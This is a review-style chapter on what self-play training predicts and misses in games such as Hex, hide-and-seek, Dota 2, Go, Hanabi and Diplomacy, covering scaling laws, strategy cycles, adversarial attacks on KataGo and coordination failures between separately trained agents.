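Bluffing is therefore better than checking only when q is below one third. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the agent, and how often it calls changes during training, so a bluff that beats checking at one point in training may not at another. Some strategies give no advantage until another has appeared. In hide-and-seek, for example, ramps help the seekers only once the hiders have learned to build forts.

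When q is exactly one third, bluffing and checking are equally good. If both players play perfectly, the first player can bluff with the jack at any rate from 0 to one third, as long as the rest of its strategy matches. It loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per game whatever the rate, so we can't use the reward to distinguish a player that never bluffs from one that often does.

*Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) investigated what determines which of several equally good strategies an agent learns. The training method pulls the learning policy towards a reference policy, which designers normally include to keep learning stable. When the reference chose every action equally often, all 20 runs ended with a bluffing rate of about 0.18. By changing the reference, Leal could steer the agent to almost any rate in the allowed range. The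 size of the training steps also affected the result in another small game. Runs with large steps played almost perfectly but ended at different, equally good strategies, while runs with smaller steps all reached the same one.

In chess too, training runs that differ in their random starting point can come to prefer different moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared Black's reply to the Ruy Lopez opening across four such runs. Two of the networks preferred the traditional pawn move, a6, with probabilities of 89 and 86 per cent. The other two preferred a knight move, the Berlin Defence, with probabilities of 93 and 89 per cent. The two replies are about equally good according to chess theory, so AlphaZero loses few games by choosing either.

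When players cooperate, which solution they learn can be arbitrary. *PopGen* (2026) describes a game in which agents must meet at one of four landmarks. Each trained policy kept to a single landmark, and sets of four separately trained policies covered an average of 2.8 landmarks. If each policy had picked its landmark at random, the average would have been about 2.7.

Separate training runs sometimes produce agents with compatible habits. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) paired driving agents from five independent runs, and the agents did about as well with each other as with copies of themselves. The researchers had selected these agents partly for realistic driving, which may have favoured similar habits.

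### Playing strength follows a line

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style agents to play Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. Jones set the Elo rating of perfect play at 0 and recorded the best rating that any agent reached with a given amount of training computation. Between the levels of random and perfect play, these ratings lie close to

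Elo = 510 × log10(C) - 430 × n - 4,400

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and n is the width of the board. Ten times as much computation adds 510 points, and one extra row and column subtracts 430.

Jones stopped at 9-by-9 because the program used as the standard of perfect play could not handle larger boards, but the formula can be extrapolated to 10-by-10. Setting Elo to 0 and n to 10 gives log10(C) = 8,700/510, or about 17.06, so perfect play on that board should take about 1.1 × 10^17 operations. The same calculation for 9-by-9 gives 1.6 × 10^16, about a seventh as much. The published coefficients are rounded, which could shift either total by a factor of two, but the ratio between them stays close to seven. An agent trained with a tenth of the required computation should have an Elo rating of -510 and score about 5 per cent against a perfect player.

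This forecast doesn't require training an agent on the larger board. Jones tested the method by fitting the formula only to smaller boards and comparing its predictions with known results on larger ones. The formula predicted those results well, and the error shrank quickly as more small boards were included in the fit.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found the same kind of relation in Connect Four and in Pentago, a five-in-a-row game with a rotating board. They trained six agents for each combination of settings and expressed the result as the expected score of an agent trained with computation C1 against one trained with C2:

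expected score = 1/(1 + (C2/C1)^α)

The exponent α was 0.55 in both games, so an agent with ten times its opponent's computation should score 78 per cent. Jones's results for Hex correspond to an α of about 1.3, which gives 95 per cent. Neumann and Gros could not explain the difference, though they suggest that the games or the network designs may be responsible. Extrapolating therefore requires measuring α for the particular game and network design. The trend also ends at perfect play, where more computation can't help.

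Jones had wondered whether an agent's strength would jump when it discovered a key insight, but found no such jumps in Hex. The agents' strategies may still have changed abruptly. Baker and colleagues point out that a rating can't distinguish learning a new skill from improving an old one. As in the dispute over sudden abilities in language models, whether progress looks smooth depends partly on what researchers measure.

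### Tests beyond the fitted range

Most evidence from self-play still comes from small board games. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites the results for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago when it discusses how strength grows with computation. Single-player games provide a stricter test of extrapolation. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, an exploration and survival game. To calculate Elo ratings without opponents, they gave two agents the same 1,024 game set-ups and counted the higher score in each as a win. They fitted a line to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 operations and compared its predictions with larger runs.

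| Game | Operations | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +40.8 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | -44.5 |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +80.2 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +80.9 |

An error of 80 Elo points is the difference between an expected score of 50 per cent and 61 per cent, which is good for a forecast at 100 times the computation. But both of the longest forecasts were too high, and in Craftax the last tenfold increase in computation brought only about half of the 224 points the line implies. The line may be starting to bend, though two games are too few to tell. The average game score was much harder to extrapolate than Elo.

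Agents in Craftax also changed skills in a way that the line didn't show. At around 3 × 10^14 operations, they learned to enter the dungeon, which earns more reward, and largely stopped fighting enemies. For a while, the smaller of two networks did better than the larger one. Zheng and colleagues suspect that an agent that swaps one skill for another doesn't need a bigger network, and that the smaller network benefited from seeing more of the game for the same computation.

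Self-play can go wrong in a similar way. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) found that playing strength in Checkers and in Oware, a board game in which players capture seeds, rose steadily with network size and then abruptly fell. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since agents trained with different settings rated higher. Both games end with few pieces left, so the same simple endings recur often in the training data. The largest Oware networks became better at evaluating these endings but worse at evaluating openings, including some they had evaluated well earlier in training. Evaluating the endings better helps little, because the search can solve them anyway. The measurements fit the explanation that the frequent endings caused the fall in strength, but removing late positions from the training data did not fix the problem.

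A bigger network can also fail to help. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that a network enlarged partway through training regained the strength of the smaller one it came from but did not surpass it in the time available.

### The same discoveries in the same order

Agents trained in separate self-play runs can also learn the same things. In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek charts, three independent training runs go through the six stages. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero on chess a second time and tested when each network came to represent various human chess concepts. They found "remarkable consistency" between the two runs. The value of the pieces came first, mostly between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. King safety and mobility began to influence the network's evaluations at about 32,000 steps, and standard openings appeared between 25,000 and 60,000.

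A plausible reason for this order in chess is that giving a piece more freedom to move is of little use to a player that doesn't yet know what the piece is worth. The reason is stronger in hide-and-seek, because seekers can't climb into a fort until the hiders have built one. But it is easier to find such reasons after the first run than before it.

An earlier run can make a behaviour predictable even if nobody could have derived it from the objective. Someone who had watched one full run of hide-and-seek could reasonably have expected box surfing in the next if the settings stayed the same. But a few runs cannot show precisely how often a behaviour will appear. If a set-up produced all six stages in only 37 per cent of runs, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing all six in each of three runs.

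The Ruy Lopez result shows how such a forecast can fail on details. Chess knowledge developed similarly in the two runs whose concepts McGrath and colleagues compared, yet across four runs the networks split evenly over a single reply. Forecasts of rare habits may be the least reliable. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) compared five self-play runs of a cooperative game in which players give one another hints. The common conventions were consistent across runs, and every large difference was in a category that covered less than 1 per cent of plays. An overseer worried about rare behaviour can't learn much about it from one earlier run.

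### When a change of settings changes the result

Forecasts based on an earlier run also depend on keeping the settings the same. In hide-and-seek, cutting the batch from the normal 64,000 chunks of experience to 32,000 only slightly increased the number of games the agents needed to reach ramp defence. At 16,000, training failed to converge, and the result at 32,000 gave no reason to expect this.

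Baker and colleagues also varied how much the arena changed from game to game.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, varied shapes | random | none | 2 |
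| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | none | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

Reducing the teams to one agent each made no difference in arenas with walls, but cut the number of stages from four to two in arenas without them. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this. Baker and colleagues attribute the missing stages to reduced variety. However, hiders often put their boxes against walls, so removing the walls made forts harder to build as well as making the arenas more alike.

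A small change in one number can change the strategy that agents learn. In another version of the game, hiders earned extra reward for eating food while out of sight. Food kept reappearing at new places in a central square, so the best plan was to build a fort around the whole square. Hiders learned to do this after about 15 billion steps of experience when the square's sides were one sixth as long as the arena's, and after 45 billion when they were one fifth as long. When the sides were one quarter as long, hiders ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

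### OpenAI's second run

Overall strength was fairly repeatable across training runs in Dota 2. Berner and colleagues trained four small versions of their system with identical settings, and the ratings typically differed by about 2 TrueSkill points, enough for the stronger version to win about 58 per cent of games. These runs covered only the early part of training.

The full-scale comparison is less direct. Over ten months of training, OpenAI Five's designers changed the game version, the network or the training settings more than twenty times, each time transferring what the old network had learned to a new one. They later trained another agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final game version, network and training settings. Rerun reached a win rate of over 98 per cent against the final OpenAI Five using 150 petaflop/s-days of computation, about 20 per cent of what the original had used,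 and was still improving when they stopped training it.

Anyone forecasting Rerun from OpenAI Five would have correctly expected a very strong player but overestimated the compute required by a factor of five. Rerun needed less compute only because the designers had already spent ten months finding out which settings worked. OpenAI Five also levelled off below the strength that Rerun reached, which suggests that the many changes made during its training had held it back.

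Rerun's reward and TrueSkill rating also fell when its heroes began to use an item called the Divine Rapier, a problem that had not appeared in the first run. When the designers repeated the experiment without the item, the rating kept rising. A hero that dies drops its Rapier, and any teammate or enemy can pick it up. Berner and colleagues suggest that this made rewards vary so much that the network could no longer estimate them reliably.

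In the first run, the designers added the Rapier only after raising team spirit to 1. At lower values, a hero's reward depends more on which teammate gets the item, which would increase the variation. The experiment without the Rapier shows that the item caused the decline, but the role of team spirit is still a hypothesis. The designers saw no reason beforehand why the order of their additions should matter.

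### How far a forecast can reach

Forecasts of overall strength have the best support, as long as someone has measured the slope for the same game and the same kind of network. They still need checking as training increases, because the curve can bend or, as in Oware, turn downwards. They predict how often an agent will win but not how it will play. Forecasts of the order of discoveries have some support when the settings stay the same, although the evidence comes from a handful of runs.

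Earlier runs can give at most rough odds that a particular strategy will appear. After the four AlphaZero runs, a sensible forecast for a fifth would give the two replies to the Ruy Lopez about equal chances. Predicting when a strategy will appear is even harder. The stages of hide-and-seek came at very uneven intervals, and in the food game a slightly larger square tripled the training needed.

Any forecast of the last stage has little support, because an earlier run shows only what happened before it stopped. If Baker and colleagues had stopped every hide-and-seek run at 200 million games, they could have repeated the experiment any number of times and seen the same four stages without any sign of box surfing, which appeared at 380 million.

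## What self-play never meets: cycles, forgetting and hidden weaknesses

In self-play, an agent's opponents are copies of itself, so it practises only against what those copies do. Longer training therefore doesn't guarantee that it will meet every strategy that could beat it. It can forget how to beat strategies the copies have dropped, and it can have a weakness that none of them exploits. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest game in which self-play goes wrong.

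### Winning every time without improving

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors through self-play, and each new version learns the best reply to the version before it. If version 1 always plays rock, version 2 plays paper, version 3 plays scissors and version 4 plays rock again. Each version beats the one before it, but version 4 is identical to version 1. A rating based only on games between each version and its predecessor would rise forever. This is an extreme case of the misleading self-play ratings that Tian and colleagues found in Go.

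An agent that plays each move with probability one third can't be exploited, because it wins, loses and draws equally often on average whatever the opponent does. This even mix is the game's Nash equilibrium, meaning that if both players use it, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. But the agent doesn't exploit anyone either. Against an opponent who always plays rock, its average score is still zero, while always playing paper would win every game.

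Strategies that beat one another in a circle are non-transitive. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (2021) defines two extremes. In a transitive game, every strategy has a rating f, and the average result of A against B is f(A) - f(B). In a purely non-transitive game, each strategy's results against all the others add up to zero. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) proved that every game of the kind it studies is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part.

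This table uses invented results for three agents. Each figure is the share of games that the agent on the left wins minus the share it loses.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.5 | -0.2 | +0.1 |
| B | -0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| C | +0.2 | -0.5 | 0 | -0.1 |

If we use the averages as ratings, A should beat B by 0.1, B should beat C by 0.1, and A should beat C by 0.2. Subtracting these predictions from the real results leaves +0.4 for A against B, +0.4 for B against C and +0.4 for C against A, the same cycle as in rock-paper-scissors. A has the highest rating and C the lowest, but A loses 60 per cent of its games against C.

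Self-play suits the transitive part of a game, where beating the latest version means an agent has improved. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that the cyclic part needs other methods. Because a game with cycles may have no single best agent, they propose building a varied set of strategies instead of searching for one winner.

How much this matters depends on the game. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) studied a class of games that they say includes chess, Go, StarCraft II and Dota. They picture the strategies of such a game as a spinning top, in which height stands for skill and width for how non-transitive the game is at that level. The top is wide in the middle, where players of similar skill can beat one another in very long cycles, and narrows towards perfect play. This suggests that cycles should cause problems for self-play early in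 training and matter less for very strong agents, though Go later provided an exception.

### Keeping old opponents in training

The oldest remedy is fictitious play, which dates from 1951. Each new version learns the best reply to the average of all earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, if the first version plays rock, the second plays paper. The third version faces an even mix of rock and paper. Paper averages +0.5 points against this mix and scissors averages 0, so the third version also plays paper. The fourth faces one rock and two papers, against which paper and scissors are equally good. If a tie always goes to the move that the previous version did not play, the first 300 versions consist of 100 rocks, 101 papers and 99 scissors. The best reply to this mix gains one point in 300 games.

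The average of all versions therefore becomes very hard to exploit, but the latest version still plays a single move and loses every game to the move that beats it. To benefit from fictitious play, a designer has to use the average and not just the newest agent.

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, which Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, keep a population of policies and work out how to combine them:

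1. Play every policy in the population against every other, and record the average results in a table.
2. Calculate a mix of these policies that none of them can beat on average.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from the mix.
4. Add the new policy to the population and repeat.

Starting from rock, PSRO adds paper and then scissors, just as naive self-play does. But it keeps all three, and the table shows that they form a cycle. The calculation gives an even mix of the three, which no other policy can beat. Larger games are much harder. A population of 100 policies has 4,950 pairings to test, and each new policy requires its own training run, which may fail to find the best reply.

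DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, trained a league of agents against different opponents. Its main agents learned to beat the whole league, including older versions, while "exploiter" agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. An exploiter didn't have to play well in general, but if it found a trick that beat a main agent, the main agent had to learn to counter it.

OpenAI Five had no exploiters. Berner and colleagues used older versions to prevent what they call "strategy collapse", in which an agent forgets how to handle a variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its immediate predecessor. The system chose these older opponents, which it met in 20 per cent of its training games, from a pool. Every ten iterations, it added the current version to the pool. Each of the N versions in the pool had a score q, and the system chose version i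 with probability

p_i = e^(q_i) / Σ e^(q_j), summed over the whole pool

This formula, the softmax, gives versions with higher scores more games. A new entry started with the highest score in the pool. If the current agent lost to an old version, that version's score stayed the same. If the current agent won, the score changed by the rule

q_i ← q_i - η/(N × p_i), with η = 0.01

In a pool of 100 versions with equal scores, each version's selection probability p is 0.01, so a defeat lowers its score by 0.01. A version that the system chooses a tenth as often loses 0.1 per defeat. Dividing by p cancels the effect of how often the system picks each version, so a version's score falls on average by η × w/N per game against the pool, where w is the current agent's win rate against that version.

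Suppose the current agent beats one old version 99 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent of the time. After 100,000 games against a fixed pool of 100 versions, the first version's score would fall by 3.9 more than the second's. If the two scores started equal, the system would then choose the second about 49 times as often as the first. Most training games are therefore against old versions that still often beat the current agent.

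Berner and colleagues compare this to fictitious play, but they used the latest policy instead of an average. The pool contained only past versions of OpenAI Five, so it could reintroduce strategies that had dropped out of use but not ones that no version had ever tried.

### Thousands of strangers

From 18 to 21 April 2019, a few days after the match against OG, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five in an event called the Arena. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative or unusual play could beat the system consistently. 3,193 teams played 7,257 games. OpenAI Five won 7,215 of them (99.4 per cent), and 29 teams won the other 42.

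The wins include 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. People often left when they were losing, and some left right after an unfavourable choice of heroes, before the main game had begun. A few probably had technical problems. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 out of 4,117, or 99.0 per cent, so including them hardly affects the win rate. However, over two fifths of all the games never reached a normal end.

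The Arena was strong evidence that OpenAI Five could beat almost any team it had not met before, but weaker evidence that no team could learn to beat it, because teams played an average of only 2.3 games. Twenty-nine teams won 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. If a team had found a method that worked nine times out of ten and used it in ten games, OpenAI Five's overall win rate would have dropped by only about 0.1 percentage points.

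### An opponent trained to find the weakness

A more direct test is to train an opponent solely to beat one particular agent. In 2020 Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained such adversarial policies against the simulated humanoids of Bansal and colleagues, which had learned by self-play. The adversary could often win by provoking small changes in its victim's movements. But the humanoids played below human level. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) explains that this left open whether they were vulnerable only because they weren't very good.

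KataGo, by contrast, plays Go far better than people. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues froze its strongest network and trained an adversary in games against it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, since its purpose was to exploit KataGo, not copy it. It used a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's, except that the search took moves from KataGo's own network at KataGo's turns. It could therefore look for moves that were good against KataGo, even if a different opponent would easily refute them.

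The attackers could show KataGo's network any position and read its output, but they could not see its weights. The adversary would have learned little from losing every game, so it started against early, weak versions of KataGo. As its win rate rose, it moved on to stronger versions, and later to versions that searched more.

The first successful attack relied on a scoring technicality: KataGo's network, playing without search, passed too early and let the game end in a position that the computer scoring rules awarded to the adversary. The attack worked in 99.9 per cent of games and took only 0.13 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing while this could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 new test games.

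Repeating the training against this protected version produced a second adversary, which exploited a weakness in how KataGo played the game itself. The following results are against the original version, without the protection against passing.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

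Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 simulations. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Extra search clearly helped KataGo, although with only 50 games the last two figures could each be off by more than ten points. The adversary used 600 simulations, and using more did not improve its results. Training it took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

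### The ring of stones

The second adversary leads KataGo to form a large group of stones in a closed ring around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could often save the group with a few moves that a human player would find, but its network evaluates the ring as safe. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99 per cent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, which is too late to be a useful warning.

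KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that the network decides whether a group is safe by combining local information in a way that fails for large groups. Tian and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for their program's trouble with ladders. Self-play would rarely correct the error, because neither copy has a reason to build such a ring. Even if one appears by chance, both copies misjudge it, so the side that could capture it may never try.

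The adversary loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who in turn beat amateurs. Wang and colleagues take this cycle as evidence against the idea that play in Go becomes almost transitive at a high level. Czarnecki and colleagues' picture could still hold close to perfect play, if KataGo is not yet close enough. In practice, though, a superhuman system can still be part of a cycle.

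People can learn the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the adversary's games and used the method without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to beat anyone.

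The same weakness exists in other programs. Without any further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was predicting KataGo's moves rather than those of its actual opponents. People who understood the idea could adapt better, and have used it to beat both programs and two others, FineArt and Sai.

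### Patching KataGo

Since December 2022, KataGo's training has included games that start from ring positions, at first 0.08 per cent of its self-play games and later a few tenths of a per cent. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version that ran only 32 simulations per move. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the patched network, and it then won 47 per cent of games with a slightly different ring, even when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move.

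Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In the first, KataGo and an adversary took turns training over nine rounds. KataGo played the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its training games and itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The second defence replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly instead of building up from small neighbourhoods.

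| Program under attack | Attack | Program's simulations per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | new ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | final adversary of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
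| KataGo after nine rounds | adversary trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the new ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. The adversary trained separately from the arms race almost stopped winning once KataGo searched more. Still, every defended program lost a large share of its games to some new attack, even while playing at a superhuman level or, for the transformer, a top human level.

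The arms race shows why patching is difficult. After each round, KataGo usually won more than 95 per cent of its games against the adversary it had just trained against, and it kept beating the earlier ones. Yet each new adversary found another version of the ring, with a different size, position or group of stones inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, because the same defence works against every version, but KataGo learned to handle the examples without learning the general rule.

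In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received an input marking the moves the rule forbids. The adversary needed only 6 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo to find the mistake.

Neither attackers nor defenders have a simple advantage in computation. Finding an attack takes little computation compared with training a Go program from scratch, but in the arms race, finding attacks took 18 times as much as learning to stop them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work if finding new ones took less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a faster method that searches for situations in which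 agents fail and does not need to train a new opponent.

### What causes the weakness, and where KataGo stands in 2026

The vision transformer also failed, so Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. They suggest that an agent that only plays its equal may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails badly elsewhere.

Later evidence complicates this. In the 2025 conference paper *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two Go networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. One used only layers that combine neighbouring points, and the other mixed these with transformer layers. They tested both on 24 games from the original attack and reported an "attack probability" of 70.44 per cent for the first network and 23.91 per cent for the mixed one.

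The first network's failure suggests that the weakness can appear without self-play. Strong human players seldom build such rings either, so a network trained on their games may have the same gap. The mixed network's lower figure suggests that design matters too, but nobody in this experiment trained a new adversary against it, and KataGo's own patches had also looked good against old attacks.

KataGo's training site announced a very strong new network in April 2026, and it now has the highest rating among networks with enough games for a confident estimate. The newest version that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024, so their results don't show whether the 2026 networks still misjudge rings.

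A well-publicised series in July 2026 doesn't settle the question either. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game to KataGo and won the next two. According to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), he won the second game with a two-stone head start and became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game. Two stones are a large advantage at this level, so a hidden weakness isn't needed to explain the win. By contrast, Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had given a KataGo bot nine stones.

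### How a high rating can hide a severe weakness

A rating summarises a player's results against the opponents it has met. If one ordinary game in 10,000 led to a ring and KataGo lost every such game, its average score would fall by at most 0.0001, or less than a tenth of an Elo point against an equal opponent. No realistic number of rating games would reveal the problem.

Applying the Elo formula to the adversary's results instead puts it 623 points above KataGo, based on its 97.3 per cent win rate, even though amateurs can beat it. A single rating per player cannot represent all these results. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) makes the general point that when play is non-transitive, results against one type of opponent can't establish how strong a strategy is.

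KataGo's developers warn on their site that its ratings may be slightly inflated because KataGo networks play only one another. They base the ratings on about two million games and use a variety of networks to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects. This variety helps if the networks have different weaknesses, but if they all misjudge rings in the same way, none will exploit the others' mistakes, however many games they play.

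There is good evidence that positions like these are rare in ordinary play, and one might argue that the weakness therefore hardly matters. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they did. Someone who uses KataGo to review a normal game can still rely on most of its advice, and an occasional wrong evaluation does little harm.

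The reply holds only when the situations a system meets don't depend on its weaknesses. An opponent who has something to gain from finding those weaknesses, and who can practise against the system or a similar one, can bring about the rare position in almost every game. Keeping a program secret offers only partial protection, since people have used the trick against programs that the researchers never trained on. Wang and colleagues mention automated trading as a field where such failures could be costly. Other traders would profit from looking for them.

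Rarity also offers less protection when a system is heavily used or when a single error does serious damage. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases will happen about 100 times a day in a system that handles a million cases daily, even if nobody is trying to cause it.

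## Games where the players' interests partly coincide

KataGo lost to opponents trained to beat it. Self-play agents can also fail with partners that share their goal, because two agents that each play well with their own copies may misinterpret each other's actions.

In a two-player zero-sum game, theory largely rules this problem out. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods converge on an equilibrium, which in a balanced game protects a player from losing on average to any opponent. If there are several equilibria, as with the different bluffing rates in Kuhn poker, it doesn't matter which one the agent learns.

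When players have to cooperate, the choice of equilibrium matters a great deal. Everyone can safely drive on the left, or everyone on the right, but a mixture is dangerous. In Bakhtin and colleagues' clearest example, agents that developed a language through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

### Ten levers

In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) reduce the problem to a game with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without talking. If they pull the same one, they earn its payoff, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9.

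In one coordination game, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine better levers and scores 1 with its copy. A separately trained agent usually settles on a different one, so such pairs match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play doesn't favour it because an agent and its copy score higher on any of the others.

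Hu and colleagues' method, other-play, changes the training partner. It looks for the policy π that maximises

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where J is the expected reward, π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. The nine better levers are interchangeable, so a relabelled partner is equally likely to pull any of them, and choosing one earns only 1/9. No relabelling can turn the tenth lever into another, so choosing it earns 0.9. Training now favours the lever that a stranger using the same method would also pick.

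### Private codes in Hanabi

The card game Hanabi is a much harder test. The players work together to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, for a maximum of 25 points. They see their partner's cards but not their own, so they depend on a limited supply of hints. Each hint points out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. Three misplayed cards end the game.

Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. They then paired every agent with the others trained by the same method.

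| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score with separately trained partners |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-play with card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Testing the plain self-play agents only with their own copies would have shown near-perfect play. The agents had turned hints into a private code. One agent hinted at the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, while another agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

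The five colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them separately for each player during training. This breaks codes that give a particular colour a special meaning, but not codes that treat all colours the same. One other-play agent learned a code of the second kind, in which a hint of any colour means "play your fifth card". Card prediction, an extra training task in which the network predicts whether its cards are playable, also helped, by encouraging agents to act on what they knew about the cards.

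Hu and colleagues also asked 20 members of a board game club to play with two bots. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with a leading self-play bot. They lost all three lives in 45 per cent of games with the other-play bot and 85 per cent with the self-play bot. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so even success with separately trained partners can greatly overstate how well an agent will work with people. The experiment was small, but the other-play bot did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on three.

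Avoiding private codes can lower agents' scores with their own copies. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a method whose basic version uses no conventions. In three-player Hanabi, its agents scored 20.52 with their own copies and 20.41 with agents from other runs, while other-play agents scored 23.98 and 17.36. Agents can instead agree on a code beforehand. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), coding agents write Hanabi-playing programs for partners that follow the same published conventions, and are warned that the program with the highest self-play score may not be the best partner.

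Training an agent with copies of itself doesn't always produce a private code, as OpenAI Five's games with human teammates showed. This is probably partly because a hero who joins a fight in Dota 2 helps whether or not anyone decodes a message.

### Diplomacy with and without human examples

The board game Diplomacy combines cooperation with competition. Seven players fight for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and in the "no-press" version they cannot talk. All players issue their orders at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack, but the support works only if it exactly matches the attacking order. The game is formally zero-sum because the seven scores always add up to 100 per cent, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third. In a draw, a player with C centres scores C² divided by the sum of all players' squared centre counts. Seven equally good players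 would average 14.3 per cent each.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained without any human games. In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA took 87 per cent of the points in 26 games against top human players. A DORA agent trained for the seven-player game was then tested against SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games. One DORA among six SearchBots scored 11.0 per cent, while one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1 per cent. Both scores were below an equal share of about 14.3 per cent, so which program looked stronger depended on which one was in the majority.

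A second training run of DORA makes the cause clearer. One agent from the original run scored 7.5 per cent against six from the second run, and one from the second scored 3.2 per cent against six from the original. A difference in strength can't explain both low scores. The two runs had probably settled on incompatible conventions, for instance about which unit attacks and which supports.

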